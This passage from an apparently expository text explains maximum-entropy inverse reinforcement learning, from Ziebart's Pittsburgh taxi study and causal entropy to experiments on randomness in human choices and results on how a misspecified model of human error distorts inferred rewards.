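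To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess, computes the average features that the guess implies, and moves each weight by an amount proportional to the gap:

change in θ ∝ f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

In the example, a weight of 0 makes the three routes equally likely and gives an average of one left turn per trip. The observed average is 0.5, so the gap is −0.5, and a full step moves the weight to −0.5. The average is then 0.68 turns, so the next step moves the weight to −0.68. The weight converges to −0.83, where the routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% and the average matches the observed 0.5. The entropy of this distribution is 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the even split between two routes and 0.56 for the 75–25 split.

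The gap is also the gradient of the log likelihood, so the same steps find the weights that make the recorded paths most probable under the exponential formula. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log likelihood has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

A real map has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all routes from each junction. They then work forwards to find how often the model visits each road. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published procedure only approximates these visit counts, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, an exact procedure recovered rewards better.

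### The taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. They described each route with 22 features, which measured its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by direction and sharpness.

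They gave each model a trip's start and destination and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

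Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated routes score higher than all others by a clear margin. The junction model applies the softmax rule to the value of the best route after each turn. The maximum-entropy model's route matched the driver's over nearly 80% of the distance, and the two agreed almost entirely on 53% of trips. Rawat and Rust mistakenly describe the first figure as the share of paths predicted correctly.

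The maximum-entropy model is slightly better than the junction model at predicting a single route, and the difference is statistically significant. Its advantage is larger when the predictions are probabilities. The average log probability of the route taken was −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for the junction model, so the maximum-entropy model assigned a typical route about 2.9 times as much probability.

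These tests measure prediction and give little evidence about why the drivers varied. The researchers fitted one set of weights, which they call a collective utility function, to all 25 drivers. Some of the spread in the fitted distribution must come from differences between the drivers' preferences, and some from traffic and passengers' requests that the 22 features leave out. A driver who never made a mistake could therefore have produced records like these.

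### The reason the authors gave

In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues give two reasons for their choice of distribution. The first is that demonstrated behaviour is "prone to noise and imperfect behavior", so matching the observed averages takes a mixture of behaviours rather than a single optimal policy. The second is ignorance about which mixture is right. Among the mixtures that match the averages, they choose the one that is "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires". The exponential form comes entirely from this second reason, since noise alone is compatible with any of the mixtures in the left-turn example.

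*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) further clarifies the observer's position by proving that the maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case loss. The worst case is taken over all behaviour with the right average features, and the loss is minus the log of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

In the left-turn example, the maximum-entropy forecast has an average loss of 0.90 however the driver behaves, as long as the driver averages half a left turn per trip. A forecast of 70%, 10% and 20% implies the same average, but its loss depends on which routes the driver takes. It would be 0.67 if the driver mixed the first and third routes, and 1.33 if the driver split trips evenly between the first two. The guarantee concerns the forecaster's loss, so it isn't evidence of how the driver chooses routes.

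The forecast should also change when the observer learns more, even if the driver behaves exactly as before. If the observer found out that this driver never takes the middle route, only the 75–25 split would match both facts, and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.56. Someone who had read the spread of the first distribution as the driver's error rate would then wrongly conclude that the driver had become more careful.

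The 2010 experiments also fit this reading. In one, simulated mechanics tested and replaced car parts. The researchers generated the mechanics' behaviour by adding Gaussian noise to the ordinary optimal value of each action and choosing the action with the highest total. Their own formula would describe a different process if it were a theory of how the mechanics choose. They were using the model to forecast behaviour that arose in another way, and it still predicted the mechanics' actions better than a method based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

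### How a rule for observers became a description of people

The fitted formula is the same whether it is derived from maximum entropy or from the assumption that the driver is Boltzmann-rational. An observer who makes that assumption, with a choice temperature of 1, and fits the weights by maximum likelihood also gets −0.83 per left turn. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two methods are equivalent for any reward that is a weighted sum of features.

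The difference matters when someone uses the weight to help the driver. As in the previous section, always recommending the first route helps if the left turns are errors, but not if the driver has reasons that the observer can't see. If the spread only represents the observer's ignorance, the observer can't derive advice from the model without adding a claim about the driver.

Early descriptions focused on prediction. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) presents the method as a way to predict human decisions, with a utility function that explains behaviour "within the probabilistic model". *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) also starts from the problem of predicting people from few examples. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting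 Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) instead describes the task as estimating an "unknown process".

Neural networks probably did much to change the interpretation. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with a network that computes the reward, so the method could handle images and robot control. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument no longer applies to such a reward, although the method still seems to work well. The maximum-likelihood argument still applies, but it requires a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Fu and colleagues made this model explicit in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which they introduced in 2018. Their proof that training recovers the true reward, up to changes like the district bonuses, assumes that the expert follows the softmax policy for that reward.

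Gleave and Toyer (2022) begin with the method's assumption about the demonstrator, whom it models as maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus that "rewards randomising between actions". They add that the bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which matters because people often act suboptimally in complex tasks. These are different accounts of the demonstrator, because someone who gains from randomizing isn't making a mistake by doing it.

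The older reading survived alongside the new one, though some authors applied it to rewards instead of behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues say that the method finds a "most non-committal reward function". Gammelli and colleagues say that it finds a distribution over reward functions, but the formula they derive gives a distribution over paths. The method's forecast of behaviour is non-committal, but its reward is a single set of definite weights, such as −0.83 per left turn.

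### Trajectory entropy and causal entropy

The Pittsburgh model assumes that every action has a certain outcome, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. When chance affects the outcome, the observer has to decide whether the entropy should include the environment's randomness or only the randomness in the agent's choices.

Suppose a safe option pays 1, and a gamble pays 3 or −3 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0 on average. For such cases, the 2008 paper multiplies the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of the chance events along it. The safe path gets e¹, or 2.72. The two paths through the gamble get

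½e³ + ½e⁻³ = 10.04 + 0.02 = 10.07

so the model predicts that the person gambles 10.07/(10.07 + 2.72), or 79%, of the time.

The formula wrongly treats winning as something a person can choose. It gives the winning path a probability of 78.5% and the losing path 0.2%, although with a fair coin even someone who always gambled would win only half the time on average. As the 2010 paper explains, it is as if the person could pick the outcome by accepting a penalty equal to minus the log of its probability. Here the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, so the gamble counts as worth about 3 − 0.69 = 2.31. Losses hardly affect the prediction, and if the bad outcome were −100 instead of −3, the model would still predict gambling 79% of the time.

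Ziebart and colleagues presented this formula as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Their exact version assumes the coin has already landed, applies the softmax rule to the known payoffs, and averages over the two results. The probability is 88% if the coin landed well and 2% if it didn't. The average is 45%, which is still too high for someone who has to choose before the toss.

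The 2010 paper replaces the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when taking it:

H = Σ E[−log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The sum runs over the time steps t. Entropy over trajectories also includes the world's randomness, here the coin flip's. Even if the model kept the coin fair, counting the coin's entropy would add 0.69 to the value of the gamble, and the person would take it 42% of the time. Causal entropy counts only the person's own randomness, and maximizing it while matching features gives the soft Bellman equation from the first section. The gamble is then worth its average of 0, and the person takes it 1/(1 + e), or 27%, of the time. The two versions agree when every action has only one possible outcome, so the correction doesn't affect the taxi results.

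An observer who uses the wrong version infers the wrong values. Suppose a person takes the payoffs at face value, has no particular feeling about gambling itself, and gambles 27% of the time. Whatever weight the observer assigns to money, the trajectory formula predicts that the person gambles at least 48.6% of the time. If the observer adds a feature for gambling itself, the formula fits perfectly, but the observer wrongly concludes that the person dislikes gambling by 2.31 units.

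Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated chases, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and their moves sometimes failed. The causal model predicted the agents' actions better throughout.

The earlier formula is still in use. Gammelli and colleagues give it for environments that involve chance in their 2026 textbook. Snoswell and colleagues defend it with a new derivation, deriving it as the path distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the environment's own probabilities among those that match the observed features. This gives the formula a stronger mathematical justification but doesn't solve the problem with the gamble. The matching distribution closest to a fair coin's can still have the coin nearly always land well.

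### Three models of the demonstrator

Papers on inferring rewards use at least three models of the demonstrator, two of which are easy to confuse because both use the softmax rule. Under exact optimality, the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest value. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the demonstrator applies the softmax rule to ordinary optimal values, which assume that every later choice is optimal. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the demonstrator applies it to soft values, which include an entropy bonus for later choices.

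"Bayesian" here means that the method returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best estimate. It doesn't describe how the demonstrator chooses, and either softmax model could supply the likelihood.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes. At the first junction, drivers take either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Applying softmax to optimal values gives route 3 half the trips and the others a quarter each, while their model gives each route a third. They regard the uneven split as a defect because a route's probability then depends on how the roads branch, and can be different for the return trip.

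The worst route can even become the most likely. Let routes 1 and 2 be worth 1.2 each and route 3 be worth 1.

| Demonstrator | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | any share | the rest | 0 |
| Softmax over optimal values | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Softmax over soft values | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

If a driver behaved as in the second row and an observer fitted the third model, the observer would infer that route 3 is better than the others by 0.49, when it is worse by 0.2.

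The example doesn't show that people follow the third row. A driver who decides at each junction, and sometimes decides badly, would produce the second row, whatever its drawbacks as a statistical model. The second row is also more plausible if routes 1 and 2 differ by only a few metres at the end, since most drivers would then see two options instead of three, as with the train and the two buses.

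Neither softmax model describes a person who plans for their own mistakes. Suppose a road leads to a junction where one exit is worth 1 and the other −1. At a temperature of 1, the person takes the bad exit 12% of the time, so reaching the junction is worth 0.76 on average. Someone who knew this would prefer a sure reward of 0.9. The Bayesian model values the junction at 1, as if no mistake could happen there, and the soft value is 1.13, because adding an exit always raises it. Both models therefore predict that the person will usually choose the junction over the sure reward. A researcher using either model could wrongly conclude that a cautious driver who avoids difficult junctions dislikes the places those roads lead to.

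Assuming exact optimality also causes a simpler problem with real data. The driver in the left-turn example might use all three routes, most often the one with no turns. The only weight that makes all three optimal is zero, so an observer who assumed optimality would conclude that the driver doesn't care about left turns.

Ziebart and colleagues compared their method with maximum margin planning on a simulated helicopter. They recorded five imperfect attempts at hovering and used each method to infer a cost function from them. No cost function made the attempts optimal, and the controller built from maximum margin planning flew badly. The controller built from their own method did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. They got that improvement by keeping the inferred cost function and removing the randomness, which makes sense when the randomness is error. They knew it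 was error here because they had produced the demonstrations by adding noise to an optimal controller.

### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 study of Google Maps by Barnes and colleagues, who used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. The function captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Google's researchers used the estimates to recommend routes, and Rawat and Rust report that route quality improved by 16–24% worldwide.

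Ziebart and colleagues intended their 2008 method for both predicting and recommending routes, but the argument from ignorance supports only prediction. Recommending the route with the highest inferred reward assumes that departures from it are mistakes, and trip records alone can't show how often that is true.

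## What experiments show about randomness in human choices

Experimenters can give a person the same choice twice, or change one feature of the situation and see whether the person's choices become more random. This makes it easier to tell whether a choice was a mistake than it is in everyday life, where nobody can send a driver back to the same junction in the same traffic to find out whether a detour was a mistake.

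Psychologists often fit the softmax rule to choices like these. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, describe two ways psychologists interpret the choice temperature τ. One is as noise, where the person wants the best option but picks it unreliably or barely registers the difference in value. The other is as exploration, where the person sometimes tries an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. Several studies have fitted higher temperatures to adolescents than to adults, which could mean that adolescents are worse at acting on what they have learned or that they are more inclined to experiment. Bolenz and colleagues say that conventional tasks and models can't distinguish between these explanations. *Expecting the unexpected*, a 2023 review of how learning changes with age, describes the same difficulty.

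### The Horizon Task

In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced a task that helps with this problem. A participant plays many short games, each with two slot machines. Every play pays between 1 and 100 points, and each machine's payouts scatter around an average that stays fixed throughout the game. One machine has a higher average, but the participant doesn't know which.

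The computer sets the first four plays of each game, so the experimenters control what the participant has seen. In some games the participant plays each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The participant then makes either one free choice or six, and knows from the start how many there will be.

The analysis uses only the first free choice, when short and long games differ only in how many choices are left. A player with one choice left can't use what that choice reveals, while a player with six can use it in the next five.

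Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, describe the choice with a softmax rule that has two extra terms:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B)/τ))

ΔR is the average payout seen so far from the left machine minus the average seen from the right. ΔI is 1 if the participant has seen less of the left machine, −1 if they have seen less of the right one, and 0 if they have seen both equally. A is the number of points that the extra information is worth to the participant, and B is any general preference for the left machine.

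Both A and τ are larger in long games. The increase in A means that people seek out the machine they know less about, which psychologists call directed exploration. An observer whose model included only payouts would miss this motive and count many of these choices as noise. The increase in τ means that payouts have less influence on the choice. This increase appears even when the participant has played each machine twice, so that both offer equal information. In those games, people pick the machine with the lower observed average more often when more choices remain, which psychologists call random exploration.

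A fixed error rate can't explain that result, because the payouts on the screen are the same in both kinds of game. The other accounts of the softmax rule also fail if they keep τ constant. Hidden tastes would have to vary more in long games. The effort of paying attention gives no obvious reason for more random choices there either, since getting the first choice right earns just as many points. Suppose one machine looks 8 points better to a person whose τ is 8 in short games and 16 in long ones. They would pick the worse-looking machine 27% of the time in short games and 38% in long ones. An observer who assumed that τ was still 8 would conclude from the long games that the person saw a gap of only 4 points.

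The increase in τ doesn't prove that the randomness has a purpose, though. When a participant has seen both machines equally often, the best strategy is to choose the one with the higher average. People may choose at random because it takes less effort than careful planning, and in some settings it is nearly optimal. But planning six choices is also harder than planning one, so people may just make more errors.

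### Playing the same game twice

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, asked whether random exploration is really random. A person might follow a rule that a model of their choices leaves out, such as trusting the most recent payout more than the average. They would seem to choose erratically to an observer who looks only at averages, but they would make the same choice again given the same payouts.

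Wang and Wilson recruited 80 students and analysed the 65 who reliably found the better machine. The researchers repeated games several minutes apart, with the same four dictated plays and the same payouts, without telling the students. Participants played about 65 of these matched pairs of games on average.

If a person picks the lower-paying machine with probability p, independently each time, their two choices differ with probability

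2p(1 − p)

If someone picks the lower-paying machine with probability p = 0.3, independently each time, their two choices in the same game will differ 42% of the time. If the payouts on the screen fully determined the choice, the two choices would never differ. The calculation has to treat easy and difficult games separately. Someone who picks the lower-paying machine 10% of the time in easy games and 50% of the time in equally many difficult ones also has an average p of 0.3, but their two choices should differ only 34% of the time. An observer who expected 42% would mistake the lower rate for evidence of a hidden rule.

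Wang and Wilson made the calculation separately for each payout difference and information condition, and the participants' inconsistency fell between the two extremes. This rules out the possibility, allowed by the random utility model, that each person is perfectly consistent and τ measures only how much people differ from one another.

To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson fitted a model with two noise terms, one that takes the same value in both versions of a game and one that takes a new value each time. The repeatable term accounted for about 14% of the variance (95% interval 5% to 29%), so the other could account for up to 86%.

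These figures are bounds because a choice can change for reasons other than randomness. Where the person was looking, whether they were fidgeting and what happened in the previous game could all affect a choice deterministically, but they would differ between the two versions, so their effects are included in the model's estimate of randomness. The fitting method also underestimated the standard deviation of the repeatable term by about 32% when Wang and Wilson tested it on simulated data. A rough correction for that alone would raise the repeatable term's share from 14% to about 26%.

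The repeatable part of the variation in people's choices resembles the hidden tastes of a random utility model, because people respond consistently to something the observer has left out. The rest could be error or a taste that changes from one minute to the next, and having people play the same game twice can't distinguish the two.

Both parts were larger in long games, and they grew by about the same factor. Wang and Wilson suggest this is because people give payouts less weight when they have more choices left. If payouts count half as much, every other influence, repeatable or not, counts twice as much by comparison. This is the ambiguity between reward and temperature from the first section, and it affects the psychological interpretation because τ can rise without any increase in noise.

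Feng and colleagues analysed response times with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about the options and chooses when the total reaches a threshold. In this model, choices can become more random because the signal in the evidence is weaker, the noise is greater or the threshold is lower. All three produce the same choices, but a lower threshold affects response times differently from a lower signal-to-noise ratio. Feng and colleagues found that the threshold changed somewhat in long games, but most of the extra randomness came from a lower signal-to-noise ratio. Response times can't show whether the signal fell or the noise rose. Wang and Wilson's result supports a weaker signal, though they say that confirming this would require direct measurements of brain activity.

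### Noise in the calculation

Much of the randomness seems to arise while people are working out what to do. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources. Sensory noise affects what a person perceives, response noise enters after the main reasoning (as when someone presses the wrong key), and computational noise affects the reasoning itself.

One experiment they review separated the three kinds of noise by varying how many clues a person had to combine. Participants saw a series of tilted patterns and judged which category the series pointed to. Response noise enters once, however many patterns there are, while computational noise accumulates because it enters at every step. If each step adds the same amount of independent noise, the total noise after eight patterns has twice the standard deviation of the total after two. Noise that accumulates fitted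 participants' performance best. The researchers also repeated identical series, as Wang and Wilson repeated games, to separate random errors from consistently bad reasoning. About two thirds of the noise came from randomness in the reasoning.

This supports the view that people make errors, but not the usual assumption that one τ describes all of a person's choices. If errors accumulate with each step, a person should be less reliable on problems with more to consider, even when the difference in value is the same.

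Choices between gambles also conflict with a single τ. According to Sanborn and colleagues, people who see the same two gambles again reverse their choice about 25% of the time if the average payouts are similar. When one gamble is at least as good in every respect, two studies found reversal rates of only about 2% and 5%. A gamble with a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is worth just £1 more on average than one with those two chances swapped, yet people rarely get such choices wrong. A softmax rule over average payouts predicts the same error rate for every pair of gambles whose average payouts differ by £1. Sanborn and colleagues prefer to explain the reversals by variation in how a person values money from one choice to the next. All of these ways of valuing money rank the clearly better gamble first, so the variation matters only when the gambles involve a real trade-off.

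Researchers also report that noise in people's judgments is extreme more often than a bell curve predicts and carries over from one judgment to the next. Standard softmax models treat every choice as an independent draw. If the noise carries over, a hundred choices by one person contain less information than such a model assumes, and an observer using the model will be too confident in the values inferred from those choices.

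Computational noise can also look like exploration. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) fitted a model with two kinds of randomness to the choices of two groups of 200 people playing slot machines. One, τ, affects each choice separately. The other, learning noise, distorts the person's estimate of a machine after each payout, and the distortion stays in the estimate. People with a higher τ switched machines more often (correlation 0.71), while people with more learning noise switched slightly less often.

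When the machines' average payouts drifted over time, τ rose and learning noise fell. That fits the idea that τ reflects exploration, because checking the other machine is more useful when it may have improved. An ordinary softmax model has no term for learning noise, so its estimate of τ would have included both kinds of randomness.

### Varying an answer on purpose

Some people knowingly give different answers to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students to choose between lotteries that each paid one of four equally likely amounts. The students couldn't learn by experimenting because they saw no outcomes until the end, and they couldn't spread their risk across choices because each student was paid for only one, selected at random.

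In the first part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions far apart, without the students knowing. Of the 80 students, 90% changed their answer to at least one question. In a later part, the researchers asked the same question three times in a row and told the students beforehand. Even then, 71% gave different answers to at least one question.

Students changed their answers mostly on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. For four of the ten questions, the table shows the share of students who varied their answer when the repetitions were far apart. Amounts are in tokens worth five cents each.

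| First lottery | Second lottery | Difference in average payout | Students who varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 18, 18 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 6% |
| 23, 23, 30, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 3% |
| 38, 38, 38, 77 | 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% |
| 13, 30, 51, 81 | 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% |

A person who followed the softmax rule over average payouts with a τ of 4.25 tokens would vary their answer to the third question 39% of the time, as the students did. But they would vary their answer to the first question 75% of the time, and only 6% of the students did. Average payout is a crude measure of value because many people dislike risk, so Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each student's attitude to risk from a separate investment task. Differences in value still couldn't account for the pattern.

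The experimenters also let students pay one token to have a simulated coin choose between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. This is hard to explain with hidden tastes, because a person who prefers one lottery at that moment would do better to take it and keep the token. In a final questionnaire, nearly everyone who had given different answers to a question repeated in a row acknowledged it, and 79% said it was deliberate, typically to hedge or diversify. People may invent such reasons afterwards, but the students' behaviour is consistent with them. If they had varied their answers out of boredom, or because the repetition seemed to call for variety, they should also have done so on the easy questions.

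Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the randomness was deliberate. They acknowledge that a random utility model could fit the repeated answers if people's tastes changed between identical questions asked in a row. Fosgerau and Rehbeck cite a 2022 experiment as further evidence for deliberate mixing. In that experiment, people's choices among mixtures of lotteries correlated with how they varied their answers to repeated questions.

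These results support the idea that people sometimes choose their own probabilities, but they count against the entropy bonus as an explanation. An entropy bonus rewards mixing in every choice, and most when the values are close, whatever the options are. But the students hardly mixed when one lottery was plainly better by only half a token. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the bonus does not capture how hedging depends on the differences between the options.

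A recent replication, *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025), is less conclusive. It tested 109 students on new lotteries. They varied their answers to 34% of easy questions and 38% of hard ones when the repetitions were scattered, and to 20% and 27% when the repetitions came in a row. Manghi and colleagues attribute the difference to inattention and much of the remaining variation to strategy. But they asked each question four times in the scattered phase and only three times in a row, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva used three repetitions in both cases. A person who accidentally picks their less favoured lottery one time in ten gives differing answers in 34% of sets of four and 27% of sets of three. For the hard questions, accidental errors at a constant rate could therefore produce much of the decline, as well as the variation that remained.

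### Demonstrations and preference labels

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from demonstrations, some of which resemble the Horizon Task. A commuter new to a city can learn from trying another route and use what they learn for years. An experienced taxi driver has less to discover. If exploration explains a demonstrator's randomness, that randomness should decline as they become familiar with the options, and also when they have little time left to use what they learn. An observer with dated records could check whether it declines with familiarity.

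Annotators who compare answers for RLHF lack the main reason to explore that people have with slot machines, because choosing an answer reveals nothing new about either one and usually brings no payout that depends on its quality. The closest parallel in these experiments is the lottery question without feedback. Hedging also seems less likely, because the annotator doesn't bear the consequences of the choice. Computational noise is probably more important, since comparing two long answers means weighing many points. If it accumulates as it did with the tilted patterns, labels for long or complicated answers should be less reliable than a single τ implies. However, none of these experiments tested annotators, and most participants in the slot-machine and lottery studies described here made quick decisions about small, known kinds of reward.

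Developers could apply the same method to annotators by repeating some comparisons much later. Suppose annotators contradict themselves on 10% of repeated comparisons, but two different annotators disagree on 25%. Much of the randomness in the fitted Bradley–Terry model would then come from differences between people, so it would be wrong to treat it all as error. Even when annotators contradict themselves, they may have changed their minds rather than made a mistake.

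## How a wrong model of human error changes the inferred reward

An observer who infers rewards from behaviour has to assume something about people's mistakes. Under the softmax rule, mistakes are random. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and an observer who expects random mistakes may read a systematic one as a preference.

This is hard to test on real people because nobody knows their true rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, instead simulated people whose rewards and biases they chose, so they could compare the rewards an observer inferred with the true ones.

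### A limited view read as a preference

Chan and colleagues began with a perfect planner and changed one part of its calculation at a time. The simulated people this produced included one who looks only a few steps ahead, one who overestimates the chances of good outcomes, one who weighs losses differently from gains, and one who follows the softmax rule. An observer watched each one act and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate reward function. The first experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate reward functions.

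The observer used either the correct model of the person's bias or a default softmax model. Using the wrong model did much more harm than the bias itself. With the default model, the observer could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. The default model also did badly in a simulated driving task.

In one example, a person walks on a small grid with one reward at the bottom and another at the top. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and walk to it. A softmax planner who saw the whole grid would usually walk to the bottom reward only if it were not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes such a planner therefore concludes that the top reward matters little to the person, even though the person never considered it.

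Suppose the bottom reward is worth 1 and the top one 4, walking costs nothing, and the walker also makes random errors with a choice temperature of 1. The walker can't see the top reward, so they treat it as 0 and head for the bottom 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a full view and the same temperature infers that the bottom reward is better by 1, when it is worse by 3. Watching more of the same walks makes the observer more confident in this mistake. Assuming another temperature doesn't help, because at any positive temperature the observer infers that the more frequent choice is better. An observer who knew about the limited view would learn nothing about the top reward from these walks, but could watch the walker start closer to it.

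Chan and colleagues fixed the default softmax model's temperature at 0.1, so some of the error in the inferred reward may come from that setting rather than from the softmax rule. They also found that, in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who used the default. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a steep discount on later rewards, did better than one who assumed softmax errors.

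### Mistakes that reveal rewards

For every bias except the one about gains and losses, Chan and colleagues found some strength at which an observer who knew about the bias learned more about rewards from the biased person than from a perfect planner. They had expected perfect planners to reveal their rewards most clearly.

In the driving task, each simulated driver had one of four reward functions, which weighted speed differently. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward they had. Drivers who looked three or five steps ahead merged if their reward put little weight on speed, but left the road to overtake if it put a lot of weight on speed. The table shows the results for an observer who knew how far ahead the driver looked. The middle column is a geometric average, and a similarity of 1 means the estimate gave every feature the right relative weight.

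| Steps the driver looked ahead | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.350 |

With four candidates, a probability of 0.25 means that the observer learned nothing.

Random errors can reveal how much better one option is than another. A perfect chooser always takes an option worth 1 over one worth 0, and does the same when the better option is worth 3. A softmax chooser with a temperature of 1 takes the better option 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer who knows the temperature can infer the difference in value from these frequencies.

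Real people's foresight also seems to be limited. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Their model mixes several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, and the mixture depends on the situation. It predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes softmax planning with no limit on foresight. But the two methods learned consistent rewards, so the study doesn't show that the standard method misread what people wanted.

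### Which mismatches the softmax model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive which wrong assumptions are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Their observer chooses a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true. An assumption is harmless by the weaker of their two standards if this reward and the true one have the same best policies, and by the stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

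The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard even when it misdescribes the agent, as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every state. The agent in the first section who usually takes the best of three options but sometimes picks at random meets this condition. The model identifies that agent's best option but fails the stricter standard, because it scores the other two as equal. The short-sighted walker usually goes the wrong way and so doesn't meet the condition.

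By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model and the maximum-causal-entropy model, which applies the softmax rule to soft values, tolerate only a wrong temperature. If a person's temperature is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are all half their true size, but their order is correct. A model that assumes exact optimality tolerates no mismatch by either standard.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong temperature as a rescaled reward. It shows that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative mismatch, so the bound is 25 times as large for a 50% mismatch as for a 10% mismatch.

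Scale still matters if a system weighs the inferred reward against something else. Suppose a household robot could do a task worth 3 to its owner, using electricity that costs 2. If the inferred rewards are half their true size, the robot values the task at 1.5 and doesn't do it.

### How a slight mismatch can reverse a ranking

None of these models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future or what the person's actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. However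 small the error in the discount, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

The error comes from large amounts that nearly cancel. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.99 can pay 99 now to receive 100 at the next step. The deal is worth −99 + 0.99 × 100 = 0 to them, so they usually prefer an alternative worth 0.5. An observer who knows about the later payment and the alternative, but assumes a discount factor of 0.98, infers an upfront cost of 98, because the deal is then also worth −98 + 0.98 × 100 = 0. Someone who plans for this person with the inferred cost and the correct discount factor would value the deal at −98 + 0.99 × 100 = 1 and wrongly choose it over the alternative. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

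Skalse and Abate also show that slightly different behaviour can imply a completely different reward. A person with a temperature of 1 who values A 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time. If they value B more by the same amount, they choose A 49.75% of the time. A bias that shifts their choices by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. The mistake loses little reward if the person is almost indifferent. But someone with a temperature of 100 who values A more by 1 also chooses it 50.25% of the time, and for them the same mistake loses a hundred times as much reward.

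The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent because they use different definitions of robustness. The weaker 2023 definition allows behaviour very unlike softmax as long as the best action remains the most frequent. The 2024 result about small changes applies to every slight departure from softmax, including those that make a worse action the most frequent. A wrong temperature is harmless in both papers, since the 2024 distance ignores the scale of rewards.

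These worst-case results don't show how often such errors occur in practice. They also allow the reward to be almost any function. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some functions in advance could prevent the worst errors, as long as the true reward is not one of those ruled out. In the deal example, an observer who already knew the upfront cost could not have misjudged it.

### Fitting the temperature to the feedback

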